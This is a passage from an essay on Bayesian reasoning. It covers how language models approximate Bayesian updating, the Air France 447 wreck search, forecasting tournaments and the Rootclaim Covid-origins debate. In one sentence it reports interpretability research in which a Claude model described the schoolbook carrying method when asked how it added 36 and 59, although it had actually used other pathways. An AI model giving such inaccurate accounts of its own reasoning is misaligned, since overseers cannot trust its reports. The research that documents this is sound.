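The same holds for any mixture of tasks. If $h$ is what the network has seen so far and $\tau$ stands for a task, the prediction with the lowest average penalty is

$$q^*(x\mid h)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid h)\,P(x\mid \tau,h),$$

which is what a Bayesian would predict if their prior were the frequency of each task in training. While the network processes $h$, its parameters stay fixed. Any updating on the coin in front of it happens within the calculation that training has produced.

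The argument identifies the best prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. There are about 10^30 possible series of 100 tosses, so the network can't learn a separate frequency for each. It has to learn a shortcut, such as counting how many more heads than tails have come up. In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on prediction and gambling tasks whose Bayesian answers they could calculate, and found that the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from those answers.

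The universal version of the argument replaces the coins with random computer programs. If short programs come up more often than long ones, then the target of training is approximately Solomonoff's universal prior, at least for programs that finish in a reasonable time. *Learning Universal Predictors* applies this idea by training networks on the output of such programs. Ordinary text contains a vast range of patterns, so training on it may move a model towards the universal end of the scale that Genewein and colleagues describe, even though the text isn't the output of random programs.

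However, a network that has learned only from the two types of coin may fail to predict a coin that strictly alternates, as would the ideal Bayesian with the same prior. Whoever chooses the training data is still choosing the prior. Prediction is also usually only the first stage of training. Developers then reward the model for good answers, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that they typically treat the predictor as just a starting point for this second stage. A model that has learned to get rewards may no longer give honest probabilities, and the argument about penalties doesn't apply to it. The paper's own agents would instead use their predictions of the future to choose their actions.

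Networks can also depart from the Bayesian target in useful ways. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to fit linear relationships drawn from a fixed pool. Networks trained on a small pool behaved like a Bayesian reasoner who knew exactly which relationships it contained. When the pool was large enough, they behaved more like one who expected any linear relationship, so they did better on new relationships than a Bayesian reasoner who expected only those in the pool.

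### Whether language models update like Bayesians

It is hard to test whether a large language model is Bayesian because nobody knows its prior. One property doesn't depend on the prior. A Bayesian can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction, because if they could, they should have changed it already. Someone who has seen one head from an unknown coin in the example above predicts heads with a probability of 68%. If the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 76.5%, and if it is tails, it falls to 50%. The average is

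$$0.68\times0.765+0.32\times0.5=0.68,$$

the same as before. Mathematicians call a series of numbers with this property a martingale.

In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested whether language models of the time, such as Llama 2, learned from examples as a Bayesian would. They gave the models a series of observations whose order carried no information, and had each model extend the series many times by sampling from its own predictions. They checked whether the predictions drifted, and whether the models' uncertainty shrank as fast as it should with more data. (A Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin's bias roughly halves when the number of tosses quadruples.) In three experiments they found violations of both requirements, and concluded that these models' learning from examples was not Bayesian.

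The conclusion is right if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian. But strong Bayesianism only requires good reasoners to be approximately Bayesian, and a rough approximation will fail an exact test given enough data. Leon Chlon and colleagues (2025) trace the violations to how transformers track word order. A model trained mostly on text, where order matters, has trouble ignoring order in a series of coin tosses. Chlon and colleagues argue that the models are close to Bayesian on average over different orderings. This explanation is reasonable, but a person whose answers depended on the order of irrelevant facts would still be making a mistake.

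Ritwik Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave language models series of coin tosses and compared their predictions with those of Bayes' rule. The models often began with poor priors, but with enough tosses they broadly followed the correct updates. Most of the remaining error came from these priors.

Models do worse when they have to work out what the evidence means. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2025), Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round the model saw three flights differing in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, chose one, and learned which the user preferred. A Bayesian program that tracked the user's likely preferences chose the preferred flight about 80% of the time by the end, against 33% for guessing. Most of the language models hardly improved after the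 first round.

Qiu and colleagues then trained models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. This improved the models a lot, and more than training on the user's correct choices did, probably because the correct choice often depends on preferences nobody could know yet, while the program's guess follows from the available evidence. Models trained on flights also got better at recommending hotels and at a realistic shopping task, which suggests they had learned something fairly general about updating.

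Zhonghao He and colleagues (2025) applied the martingale idea to models that reason in words before they answer, testing whether a model's first opinion predicted which way its reasoning would shift that opinion. If models that start with 70% confidence in a claim usually end higher, and those that start at 30% usually end lower, the reasoning is entrenching opinions it should be testing. They found this pattern across many tasks, including forecasting and judging scientific papers. Where the right answers were known, models that showed the pattern more strongly tended to be less accurate.

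All of these results come from models much weaker than those that produced the proofs of late 2026, so they provide little evidence about how Bayesian current models are. The agent's forecast of less than 1% for a part of the Fermat proof is a reason not to assume that mathematical ability brings good calibration. But it is a single forecast, and events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 1% chance still happen about once in a hundred times.

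### A proof that it can't be done

While some researchers were explaining why training works, Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024) that it can't produce human-like intelligence at all. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that only needs to match human behaviour noticeably better than chance. They set out to prove that no practical method can find such a program in general, given an assumption about NP much like the one most experts already accept. They concluded that existing AI systems are at best decoys.

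The proof is a reduction. If the engineer had a fast method, anyone could use it to distinguish data that some small program predicts perfectly from data that no small program predicts better than chance. Computer scientists have good reason to think that no fast method can always make this distinction.

Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), finds a gap in the proof's move from human behaviour to data in general. The reduction works only if the engineer's method succeeds on every dataset that some small program could produce. Human behaviour is one source of data, and the proof does not show that it is a hard one.

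Behavior that a short program can predict may still be too hard to learn. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions using a code with a secret 100-bit key. A short program containing the key predicts every answer, but a learner may have to try about 10^30 keys to find it. If people chose all their words this way, nobody, including children, could learn to talk like them. Guerzhoy adds that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the biases of particular learning systems. The no-free-lunch theorems similarly depend on which cases are counted, because they give equal weight to worlds unlike ours.

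Van Rooij and colleagues meant their theorem to show that the project is hopeless, and for that they need to show that human behaviour has no property that makes it easy to learn. They could fairly ask what that property is. Nobody has a precise answer, which makes it hard to predict how far learning from data will go.

Even if a class of problems is provably hard in the worst case, a system can do well on the problems people actually give it. Doctors have used Bayesian networks, for example, even though Cooper proved that exact inference in them is NP-hard. The successes of 2026 don't directly refute van Rooij and colleagues either. Their theorem is about imitating people, and a machine could be a general reasoner without being much like a person, as with the machine whose proof had a written draft of more than 250,000 pages.

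### What would separate the law view from the toolbox view

On the law view, trained networks succeed to the extent that they approximate Bayesian inference, while on the toolbox view they have learned many methods, some of which look Bayesian in some situations. Both views can explain most results so far, partly because almost any series of predictions looks rational under some prior. A fair test must either fix the prior in advance, which Mikulik and colleagues could do because they had chosen the training tasks, or use a property that holds for every prior, such as the martingale property.

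In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on data from a process with hidden states and worked out what an ideal Bayesian would believe about those states after each symbol. The networks' internal activity represented these beliefs in the geometric pattern that the theory predicts. This supports the law view, though in a setting where the Bayesian calculation is small. Evidence from larger models suggests something more like a toolbox. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59, and found one pathway that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

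Unfamiliar combinations of familiar rules also provide evidence, because a system with one general method should handle them almost as well, while a system with many separate methods may have none that fits. In July 2026 Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on private puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in a game with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the model it replaced. This favours the view that Opus 5 relies on many separate methods. Newer models have since doubled its score on ARC-AGI-3, but they may have become more general or just acquired more methods.

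The most direct test of how much coherence helps would be to train one copy of a capable model to update correctly on simple problems with known answers, and give another copy the same amount of training on something else. Researchers could then compare the two on hard problems very unlike the training, such as finding the cause of a fault in an unfamiliar machine. The flight experiment is a small version of this test, and its result favours the law view, although hotels and shopping are fairly similar to flights. If the copy trained to update were also better at thinking of the right hypotheses, strong Bayesianism would gain a new kind of support. If only its probabilities improved, Chapman would be right that updating is a small part of reasoning.

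## Using Bayesian updating in practice

Updating may be only a small part of reasoning, but people often do it badly. They can sometimes avoid mistakes by writing the numbers differently.

### A screening test in whole numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people take a screening test for a disease. Ten of them are ill, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 95 also test positive. Only 8 of the 103 people who test positive are ill, so someone who tests positive has about an 8% chance of being ill.

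The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer with more work. Before the test, the odds of illness are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A positive result has a probability of 80% for someone who is ill and 9.6% for someone who is healthy, so the likelihood ratio is about 8.3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 8.3 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. With whole numbers, one only has to divide 8 by the sum of 8 and 95. The counts also already reflect how rare the disease is, which makes its rarity hard to forget.

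Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave this problem and 14 others to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Some versions used percentages and others used whole numbers. An answer counted as Bayesian only if it was right to within rounding and the student's notes showed a correct method. In the usual layout, students gave Bayesian answers 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with whole numbers. A shorter layout, which left out the base rate and saved a step, raised these figures to 28% and 50%.

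The most common mistake was giving the share of all people who are ill and test positive, which is 8 in 1,000 here. Others gave the share of ill people who test positive, which is 80%. Doctors also make this second mistake. In 1982 David Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 doctors put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70% to 80%, when the right answer was about 8%. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) gave doctors diagnostic problems in whole numbers, 46% reached the Bayesian answer.

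Later experiments have been less encouraging. McDowell and Jacobs combined many of them in 2017 and found average success rates of 24% with whole numbers and 4% with percentages. Using whole numbers helps, but most people still get the answer wrong.

The counts also have to come from a single group in which the disease is as common as it is in real life. If a researcher tests 100 ill people and 100 healthy ones, about 80 of the ill people and 10 of the healthy ones will test positive. Ill people then make up 80 of the 90 positives, or 89%, but this figure is badly wrong for the general population because the researcher chose how many ill people to test.

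### The search for Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. Searchers found floating debris within a week, but three underwater searches over the next year failed to find the wreck. In July 2010 the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, asked the consulting firm Metron to work out where the wreck was likely to be.

Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they built their map. The aircraft had reported its position every ten minutes, and from the time its messages stopped, the BEA calculated that it must have crashed within 40 nautical miles of the last report. Inside this circle, the team mixed three distributions:

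- One, with a weight of 35%, treated every place in the circle as equally likely.
- Another, also with 35%, was a bell curve centred on the last known position. It came from nine earlier crashes in which pilots had lost control at cruising height, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began.
- The last, with 30%, came from simulating how wind and currents had carried the recovered bodies, and running the simulation backwards. It got less weight because nobody knew the currents well.

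The weights were judgements that the team reached in discussion with the BEA. The team then represented the map by 75,000 points, each with an equal weight $w_n$. If $p_n$ is the probability that a search would have found the wreck at point $n$, the new weight after the search fails is

$$w_n'=\frac{(1-p_n)\,w_n}{\sum_k(1-p_k)\,w_k}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with the failure as the evidence. Places that the searchers covered well lose weight, and all the others gain.

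The team had to estimate $p_n$ for each search. They used 0.9 for the sonar scans of the seabed. The first underwater search was harder to judge because it relied on two beacons, one on each flight recorder, that should have sent sound pulses for about 40 days. Ships had towed listening equipment along the planned route and heard nothing. The team assumed that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash and that the equipment would detect a working beacon within range 90% of the time. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they were mounted so close together that the crash would destroy both or neither, the chance was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The team thought the second case more likely and settled on 0.77, so every point within range kept 23% of its weight before rescaling.

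A simplified example with invented starting probabilities shows how Bayesian updating works. In it, the ships listened for the beacons in the centre of the circle, scanned a second area with sonar, and did not search the rest.

| Area | Before the searches | After they fail | After they fail, if both beacons were dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (beacon search only) | 40% | 18% | 49% |
| Scanned with sonar | 20% | 4% | 2% |
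| Not searched | 40% | 78% | 49% |

The middle column already allows for dead beacons. On the team's figures, the chance that both had failed was about 16% at the start, and in this example the unsuccessful searches raise it to about 26%, which isn't enough to make the centre a good place to look. Getting from the middle column to the last one requires doubting the original 16%.

Stone (2011), in *In Search of AF 447*, recalls that data from past crashes made the failure of both beacons look very unlikely, but that the team was uneasy enough about this to draw a second map that assumed neither had worked. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, estimate that the searches so far had a combined 58% chance of finding the wreck under the first map, but only 29% under the second.

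According to BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), the next search began at the centre of the circle and skipped the areas sonar had already covered. It found the wreck after about a week, in early April 2011, about 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. The ships listening for beacons had passed over that spot in 2009. A recovered beacon made no sound when the BEA connected it to a fully charged battery.

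Updating helped by combining several failed, inconclusive searches into one picture of where it was still worth looking. Revising the model raised the probability of an area that the beacon search had seemed to make unlikely. The wreck lay in one of the revised map's high-probability areas, but both maps kept the centre fairly likely, so the revised map wasn't the only reason to look there. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, thinks it would have been even better to calculate one joint distribution over the wreck's location and the state of the beacons, since this would also have shown how likely the beacons were to have failed.

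It is harder to say how much credit Bayesian updating deserves. Oceanographers had chosen the 2010 search area from estimates of the currents, and Stone and his co-authors believe that this non-Bayesian approach delayed the discovery by up to a year. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, the statistician Welsh (2014) replies that the techniques may have mattered less than the information and beliefs that went into them, and he credits the users "rather than simply the tool". He seems right. *Search of the AF447 wreckage area*, by Ollitrault, Colin de Verdière and colleagues, reports that by the autumn of 2010 the oceanographers themselves had asked why they missed the right place and had proposed searching within 20 nautical miles of the last known position. The record of nine earlier crashes also supported searching that circle, and anyone could have used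 that record without a computer.

### Forecasters who keep score

One successful search is weak evidence that people can put useful numbers on their judgements. Forecasting tournaments test this ability on hundreds of questions. From 2011 to 2015, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a leader losing office by a certain date, and the organisers scored the forecasts by their squared error.

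The researchers gave some volunteers, chosen at random, a training module that took less than an hour. It taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. A 10% improvement is roughly the difference between a well-calibrated forecaster who answers yes-or-no questions with 72% confidence and one who answers them with 76%. The gain is modest but remarkable for an hour's training. Because the volunteers were assigned at random, the result is also good evidence that the training caused the gain.

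In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts from the tournament to see how forecasters changed their minds. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

Bayes' rule suggests we should expect this pattern, because most news is only weak evidence. Even a week without news should usually move a forecast a little. Suppose a minister has a 2% chance of resigning in any given week and the question closes in 26 weeks. The probability of a resignation before then is $1-0.98^{26}$, or 41%. If nothing has happened after four weeks, it is 36%. If the minister stays in office, a forecast left at 41% will be increasingly too high as the deadline approaches. However, people who update often also tend to read more about the questions, which may explain part of their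 success. Changing a forecast every day without learning anything would not help.

The tournament's organisers had also done much of the formulation by choosing questions with exact wording, a short list of possible answers and a date on which everyone would learn the right one.

### The Rootclaim debate

The question of how Covid-19 originated has no such date. Saar Wilf, an entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to settle disputed questions by multiplying likelihood ratios, and its analysis favoured a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan. He offered to debate anyone for $100,000. Peter Miller accepted and argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at the city's Huanan seafood market. After 15 hours of debate, both judges, who were scientists, decided for Miller.

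Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* compares six explicit calculations by people who had followed the same debate: Wilf, Miller, the two judges, Alexander and another viewer. The results span 23 orders of magnitude. Most of that range comes from Miller, but Alexander later explained in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller had not meant his most extreme odds seriously. Excluding Miller still leaves a range of about seven orders of magnitude. Excluding Wilf as well leaves a factor of 50, which is enough to turn a probability of 80% into 7%.

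Much of the disagreement was about how to weigh the fact that the first known cluster of cases was at the market. Miller argued that an escaped virus could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan, and that about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market, so the chance of its surfacing there was 1 in 10,000. Wilf answered that a likelihood ratio also requires the chance of the virus surfacing at the market if it came from animals, which he put at under 3%. He thought the chance under a laboratory leak was at least 1%, because a busy market is a good place for a virus to spread and for doctors to notice it. The likelihood ratio is 3 using 3% and 1%, but 300 using 3% and Miller's 1 in 10,000. Both men accepted that the cluster existed, but Bayes' rule does not determine which probability to use for it under a laboratory leak.

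Wilf also thought that odds as extreme as 1 in 10,000 are rarely justified, because the argument behind them may be wrong. In his example, a prosecutor says that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA from a crime scene. But if laboratories mix up samples once in a thousand cases, an innocent suspect's chance of a match is about one in a thousand, and the chance of a coincidental match hardly matters. This point is correct and important, but Alexander warns that people can take it too far. Anyone can think of 100 ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, and someone who modestly gives each a 1% chance will conclude that the probability of sunrise is only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

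Wilf blames his defeat partly on having toned down his own numbers to allow for such errors while Miller did not (*Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, 2024). Both judges, however, said they had reached their verdicts mainly by ordinary argument. One doubted that a Bayesian calculation was a suitable way to estimate the odds. The other thought that such calculations make reasoning easier to follow but not more objective, because the intuition goes into the choice of numbers, where it is harder to see.

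Another explicit calculation reached the opposite conclusion from the judges. In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, Levin multiplies likelihood ratios of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get odds of 14,900 to 1 in favour of a laboratory leak.

Nobody has settled where the virus came from, so the debate can't show whose calculation was best. But most of the calculations must have been far off as summaries of the evidence. Alexander offers a partial defence: people who argue in words may disagree just as much without noticing, and Rootclaim at least puts numbers on the disagreement. As a fair test, he suggests that Wilf could train five people in his method and see whether they independently reach similar answers to hard questions.

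### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one takes the earlier evidence into account. Miller presented a slide that multiplied the probabilities of about twenty unlikely steps. Two of the steps concerned a short stretch of the virus's genetic code that helps it enter human cells. He gave a 1 in 10 chance that scientists would choose that sequence and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add a certain extra unit in front of it, which multiply to 1 in 200. But scientists who make one odd choice may be more likely to make the other, for example because they want the virus to look natural. If so, the second choice adds less evidence than the 1 in 20 figure implies.

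Suppose the owner of a failing mail-order business suspects the courier. Before looking at any complaints, the owner puts the probability that the courier is to blame at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then three customers complain about late parcels. Each complaint has a probability of 60% if the courier is to blame and 20% otherwise, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the complaints are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the odds to 27 to 4, or a probability of about 87%.

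The three customers may, however, have been copying one angry review. In that case, the three complaints are worth no more than one. If $s$ is the chance that they share a source, the correct ratio is

$$\frac{(1-s)\times0.6^3+s\times0.6}{(1-s)\times0.2^3+s\times0.2}.$$

| Chance of a shared source | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the courier is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 87% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 70% |
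| 50% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 100% | 3 | 43% |

Even a 10% chance that the complaints share a source reduces the likelihood ratio by about two thirds. If the courier isn't to blame, three separate complaints have a probability of only 0.008, whereas copying would produce them fairly easily. So when several pieces of evidence agree surprisingly well, we should raise our probability that they have a common cause.

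The map for Flight 447 contained the same error. The team multiplied a point's weight by 0.23 for each pass of a ship within range, which gives about 0.05 for two passes over the same point. But a dead beacon would be silent on both passes, so the probability that both miss the wreck can't be lower than 0.16, the probability that both beacons had failed. On the team's own figures, it should be about 0.17.

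### Trying to be more Bayesian

The cases so far use Bayes' rule on particular questions. Some people also recommend it as a general way to think. *Against strong bayesianism* makes fun of this advice in a dialogue between Bob, a Bayesian, and Alice, who takes everything he says literally.

Bob tells Alice that good reasoning approximates ideal Bayesian reasoning, but when she tries to copy the ideal, he has to keep correcting her. Ideal Bayesians don't change their minds because of old evidence, but Bob says it would be silly for her to ignore everything she already knows about how well Bayesian methods work. She shouldn't consider every hypothesis, including that a demon is deceiving her, because that would waste her time. If a thought about the exact number of atoms in the universe pops into her head, and a higher power might have put it there, she should use common sense about when to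 update. He also tells her not to describe the whole universe in each hypothesis, not to calculate her probabilities to many decimal places, and not to be certain that she has observed what she thinks she has.

Alice then asks whether she can stop testing her ideas by making predictions, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from predicting in advance. Bob says she still needs to make predictions because she is biased. When she asks what is left of the Bayesian approach, he mentions thinking in probabilities, starting from base rates and updating often. Alice points out that other statisticians use base rates too, and that changing one's mind when the evidence changes is obvious.

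Ngo argues that Bob relies entirely on common sense to decide which features of the ideal to copy. He thinks each of Bob's remaining tips is useful but should be judged on its own merits, because linking the tips to an ideal reasoner makes them look more objective than they are. This is a strong argument against using the ideal as a source of advice, but not against the tips themselves. It also doesn't settle whether people who learn the tips as a set do better than people who don't.

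In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends making a habit of connecting opinions to things one would expect to observe, putting probabilities on them, and putting values on the outcomes. To find a probability, he imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. If he wouldn't pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars by 2030 and wouldn't sell it for $20, his probability is between 20% and 80%.

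His examples are small decisions. He wouldn't pay $10 for travel insurance with a 1% chance of refunding a $500 fare, because that chance is worth only $5. In February 2021 he estimated that an evening indoors with two friends carried a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching Covid-19. He considered catching it roughly as bad as losing 80 days of life, so the visit's risk was equivalent to losing about an hour. The numbers were guesses, but they let him compare the risk with something he understood, at a time when most people he knew were either extremely careful or not careful at all.

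Karnofsky believes these habits have made him less inclined to rule out other people's views and quicker to notice when two people are only arguing about words. He also lists drawbacks. The method favours reasons that are easy to put into numbers over experience and tradition. It can also tempt people to give a 1% chance to terrible outcomes they have no reason to expect, and then to worry about them. He acknowledges that it has "a thin track record, so far". He presents it as an interesting experiment rather than the correct way to make decisions, so he and Ngo disagree less than one might expect.

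A programmer who replied to Ngo's essay gave an example in which the Bayesian picture itself was useful. The programmer had worked on the spelling and grammar checker of a large company, whose code had passed through many hands. It was scattered over many files, and nobody remembered what it was supposed to calculate. The programmer guessed that at bottom it must combine a prior with evidence, and worked out that part of it amounted to

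$$\frac{P(v\mid w)^{a}}{P(v\mid \text{not } w)^{b}}.$$

This is a likelihood ratio, except that earlier programmers had fitted the exponents $a$ and $b$ to the data and got two different values. Using different exponents makes little sense. Suppose that $v$ has a probability of 0.01 whether or not $w$ is true, so that it is no evidence about $w$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the formula gives 0.01/0.1, and the checker would still cut the odds of $w$ to a tenth of what they were.

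The programmer looked into how the company had chosen the exponents and found that some of the checker's test data was also in its training data, which made bad settings look good. The team fixed the test and made the exponents equal, and the checker improved. Equal exponents other than 1 can be sensible. With an exponent of one third, for example, the three complaints about the courier would count as one, since the cube root of 27 is 3.

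The programmer found that the program was being tested on its training data by asking what the prior and the evidence were, and noticing that the code didn't treat the evidence consistently. Alice could correctly reply that this is a mistake in anybody's statistics, and that argument also persuaded the programmer's colleagues. Still, the programmer used the Bayesian picture as a standard for checking a system that somebody else had built. This is good evidence that the picture can help people find faults, though it comes from one person's recollection.

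### When a calculation is worth making

The search for Flight 447 and the debate about Covid-19 both concerned a single past event, and both relied on numbers that people had to estimate. But the search had several advantages. The wreck was almost certain to be somewhere in the circle, so the list of possibilities was complete. The searchers could check that their sonar worked, because it picked up objects as small as oil drums. A poor estimate would only have sent the ships to the wrong place first, and the result of each search would have corrected it. In the Covid-19 debate, the participants disagreed by large factors about the most important inputs, and no new observation was going to correct their estimates soon.

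An explicit calculation is most useful when the decision is important, the main possibilities are known, and there is some basis for the numbers. It also helps when intuition is known to go wrong, as it does with rare diseases, or when there are too many weak pieces of evidence to keep in mind. Specialists can sometimes build the model for other people to use. Stone mentions that US Coast Guard officers with no expertise in Bayesian statistics use a search-planning program every day. For most small decisions, a familiar rule of thumb is quicker and often just as good. When the possibilities aren't yet known, time is better spent finding them than calculating.

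The owner who suspects the courier could go through the calculation as follows:

1. Find a base rate before looking at the details. Other shopkeepers say that deliveries were to blame in about two slumps out of ten, so the courier starts at 20%.
2. List the alternatives, including a catch-all. The owner gives 50% to a competitor's lower prices and 30% to something nobody has thought of.
3. Estimate how probable the evidence is under every explanation, not just the favourite. Here each complaint has a probability of 0.6 if the courier is to blame and 0.2 otherwise.
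4. Ask what the pieces of evidence might have in common. With a 10% chance that the complaints share a source, the courier comes out at 70%, the competitor at 19% and the catch-all at 11%.
5. Change each input in turn and see what happens to the answer. With a base rate of 10% the courier's probability falls to 51%, and with 30% it rises to 80%. If the unknown cause would also make complaints fairly likely, at 0.4 each, it is 54%. If the chance of a shared source is 50%, it is 50%.
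6. Write the forecast down and later check its calibration along with that of others like it.

The fifth step matters most when the owner compares the results with the probability that the decision requires. Suppose trying another courier for a month costs £400 and would bring in £2,000 if the present one is to blame. The trial is worth making if the probability that the present courier is to blame is above 20%. All the answers are well above that, so the owner can stop calculating and start the trial, which will also produce better evidence. If leaving the courier meant paying a £1,300 penalty for the same gain, the probability would have to be above 65%. Only some of the answers are above that, so the owner should first phone the three customers to ask whether they had read the review.

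Large likelihood ratios on both sides are another warning sign, as Wilf pointed out during the debate. If one fact favours an explanation by 10,000 to 1 and another counts against it by 10,000 to 1, something extremely unlikely has happened whichever explanation is true. It is usually more likely that one of the ratios is wrong.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person makes 20 forecasts at 70%, about 14 should come true, but luck could easily make it anything from 10 to 18. An owner who makes one big decision a year would need decades to learn much from such a record. Practising on small questions with early answers, such as whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, is quicker. Karnofsky reports that most people are wildly overconfident when they begin this kind of practice but improve surprisingly fast. However, being well calibrated about parcels does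 not necessarily make someone well calibrated about why a business is failing.
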